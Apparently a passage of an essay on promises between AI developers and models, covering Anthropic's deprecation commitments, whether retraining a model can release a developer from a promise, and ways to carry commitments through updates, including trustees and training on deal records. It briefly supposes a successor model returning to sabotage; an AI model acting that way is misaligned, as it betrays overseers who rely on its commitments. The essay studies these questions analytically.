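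It isn't obvious to whom Anthropic made its commitments. It published them for anyone to read, and no model had to accept them. The models may be like Tom's mother, who would benefit from a lift to hospital that Marta has promised to Tom. If the promise is to the public, no model can release Anthropic from it. Even someone who doubts that models can be owed anything could then accuse the company of breaking its word if it deleted the weights.

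Anthropic has acted on some of its models' requests. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial page of advice for such users. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers could still use the model after that, and others could apply for access through the company's API. Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections without answering users' questions, so the company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, planned to run for at least three months. Employees review the essays before posting them but don't edit them, and say they will rarely veto anything.

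The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes Opus 3 as a special case, because retired models normally become unavailable to the public, though the company keeps their weights. Anthropic says it isn't committing to do the same for every model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven more Claude models that the company retired between February and the end of November 2026, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers get at least 60 days' notice and a recommended replacement. On the same page, Anthropic repeats its commitment to preserving weights and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

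Anthropic acknowledges that its main promise, to store its models, costs little to keep. The cost of keeping models available to users, by contrast, rises roughly in line with the number of models. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and a model whose owner has gone bankrupt may need protection more than most.

### Obtaining release by retraining

Suppose a developer promises a model that if it reveals every security hole it knows about, the developer will give £1 million in five years to a wildlife charity of the model's choice. The model does so. The developer then retrains it and asks whether it still wants the money to go to wildlife. The retrained model replies that it would rather the developer kept the money.

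This resembles the Russian's case, except that his wife had no part in the loss of his ideals. If she had slipped him a drug that made him love landed property, and he had then released her from her promise, hardly anyone would think she was free of it. A release counts only if the promisee gives it freely, and he doesn't give it freely if the promisor changed his wishes to get it. We can say this without deciding whether the drugged husband, or the retrained model, is a later self.

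The case is harder if the developer retrained the model to make it better at chemistry and its interest in wildlife disappeared as a side effect. The developer wasn't trying to escape its promise. The updated model may have the authority to release the developer, as a new government would, if the promise was made to the whole family of models. If it was made to a particular set of weights, the updated model has no more authority than a stranger. The developer shouldn't decide which answer is right, because it has £1 million at stake.

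The developer may not have to choose. Nobody can bring back the young Russian to ask what he wants, but a developer that has stored a model's weights can run the model again. If it has also kept the record of the negotiation, it can put the question to the model in much the same state as when the model accepted the deal. Besides being a courtesy to retired models, preserving weights keeps available the only party whose consent clearly counts.

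However, a developer could ask the stored model a hundred times in different words until it got the reply it wanted, and the model would have no record of the other 99 attempts. The developer could also lie about what had happened since the model was stored. A release obtained this way would be worth little. The developer could avoid the problem if, when making the promise, it gave trustees the right to release it, as the young Russian could have given that right to the peasants. If the trustees can consult the stored model themselves, they word the questions instead of the developer.

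### Carrying a commitment through an update

If the model made the promise, the easiest way to preserve it is to write it down. Redwood Research suggests letting a model summarise the deal it made and placing the summary at the start of its later conversations. Wren's note about Lena would serve the same purpose. But whoever controls the notes can change them, and a model reading one has no memory to check it against. A rival could even insert a promise that nobody made.

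Another method is to train the model on documents about the deal, which Redwood Research thinks is probably the best option in practice. The model then knows about the deal in every conversation, and nobody can remove that knowledge by editing a file. But developers can also train models to believe false things, so an updated model that seems to remember making a promise may wonder whether it really did. And even someone who remembers a promise perfectly well, as Marta does, may not keep it.

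Renewed assent would deal with this by asking each updated model whether it accepts its predecessor's commitments. Lena would at least learn in June, before she was tempted, that Wren was no longer willing to refuse her. But if a model can end the promise by declining, the promise only ever bound models that were willing to keep it. If the promise binds even when the model declines, the model's agreement is only evidence of how it is likely to behave, and a developer can usually train a model to agree.

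Trustees can do much more to hold people to their side of a bargain than to hold an AI model to its side. They can keep money out of the company's reach and insist on payment after everyone who negotiated the deal has left. Redwood Research recommends choosing trustees who care about the job and giving the foundation a legal structure that allows action against those who betray it. If the model's successor went back to sabotage, trustees could withhold the earlier model's payment, but this would punish the earlier model for something it didn't do and might not bother the successor.

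A company can sometimes keep the old version running for the people it made promises to. The school could have let Lena finish her course with the March model while everyone else moved to the new one. This is the most faithful solution, but it gets expensive if every version has made promises to somebody, and the school may depend on a developer that is about to retire the model. Lena would also be left with the old model's mistakes, including what it told Nadia about *castanha*.

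For most promises to customers, the company would do better to take over the promise. The school could add a setting to Lena's account that blocks translations whichever model is running, and require a week's notice before she or anyone else can switch it off. It would then not matter whether Wren had persisted, or whether the new model cared about keeping its word. This works for promises that software can enforce, but if Wren had also promised to tell Lena frankly when her essays were bad, the school would need to test whether the new model still does so.
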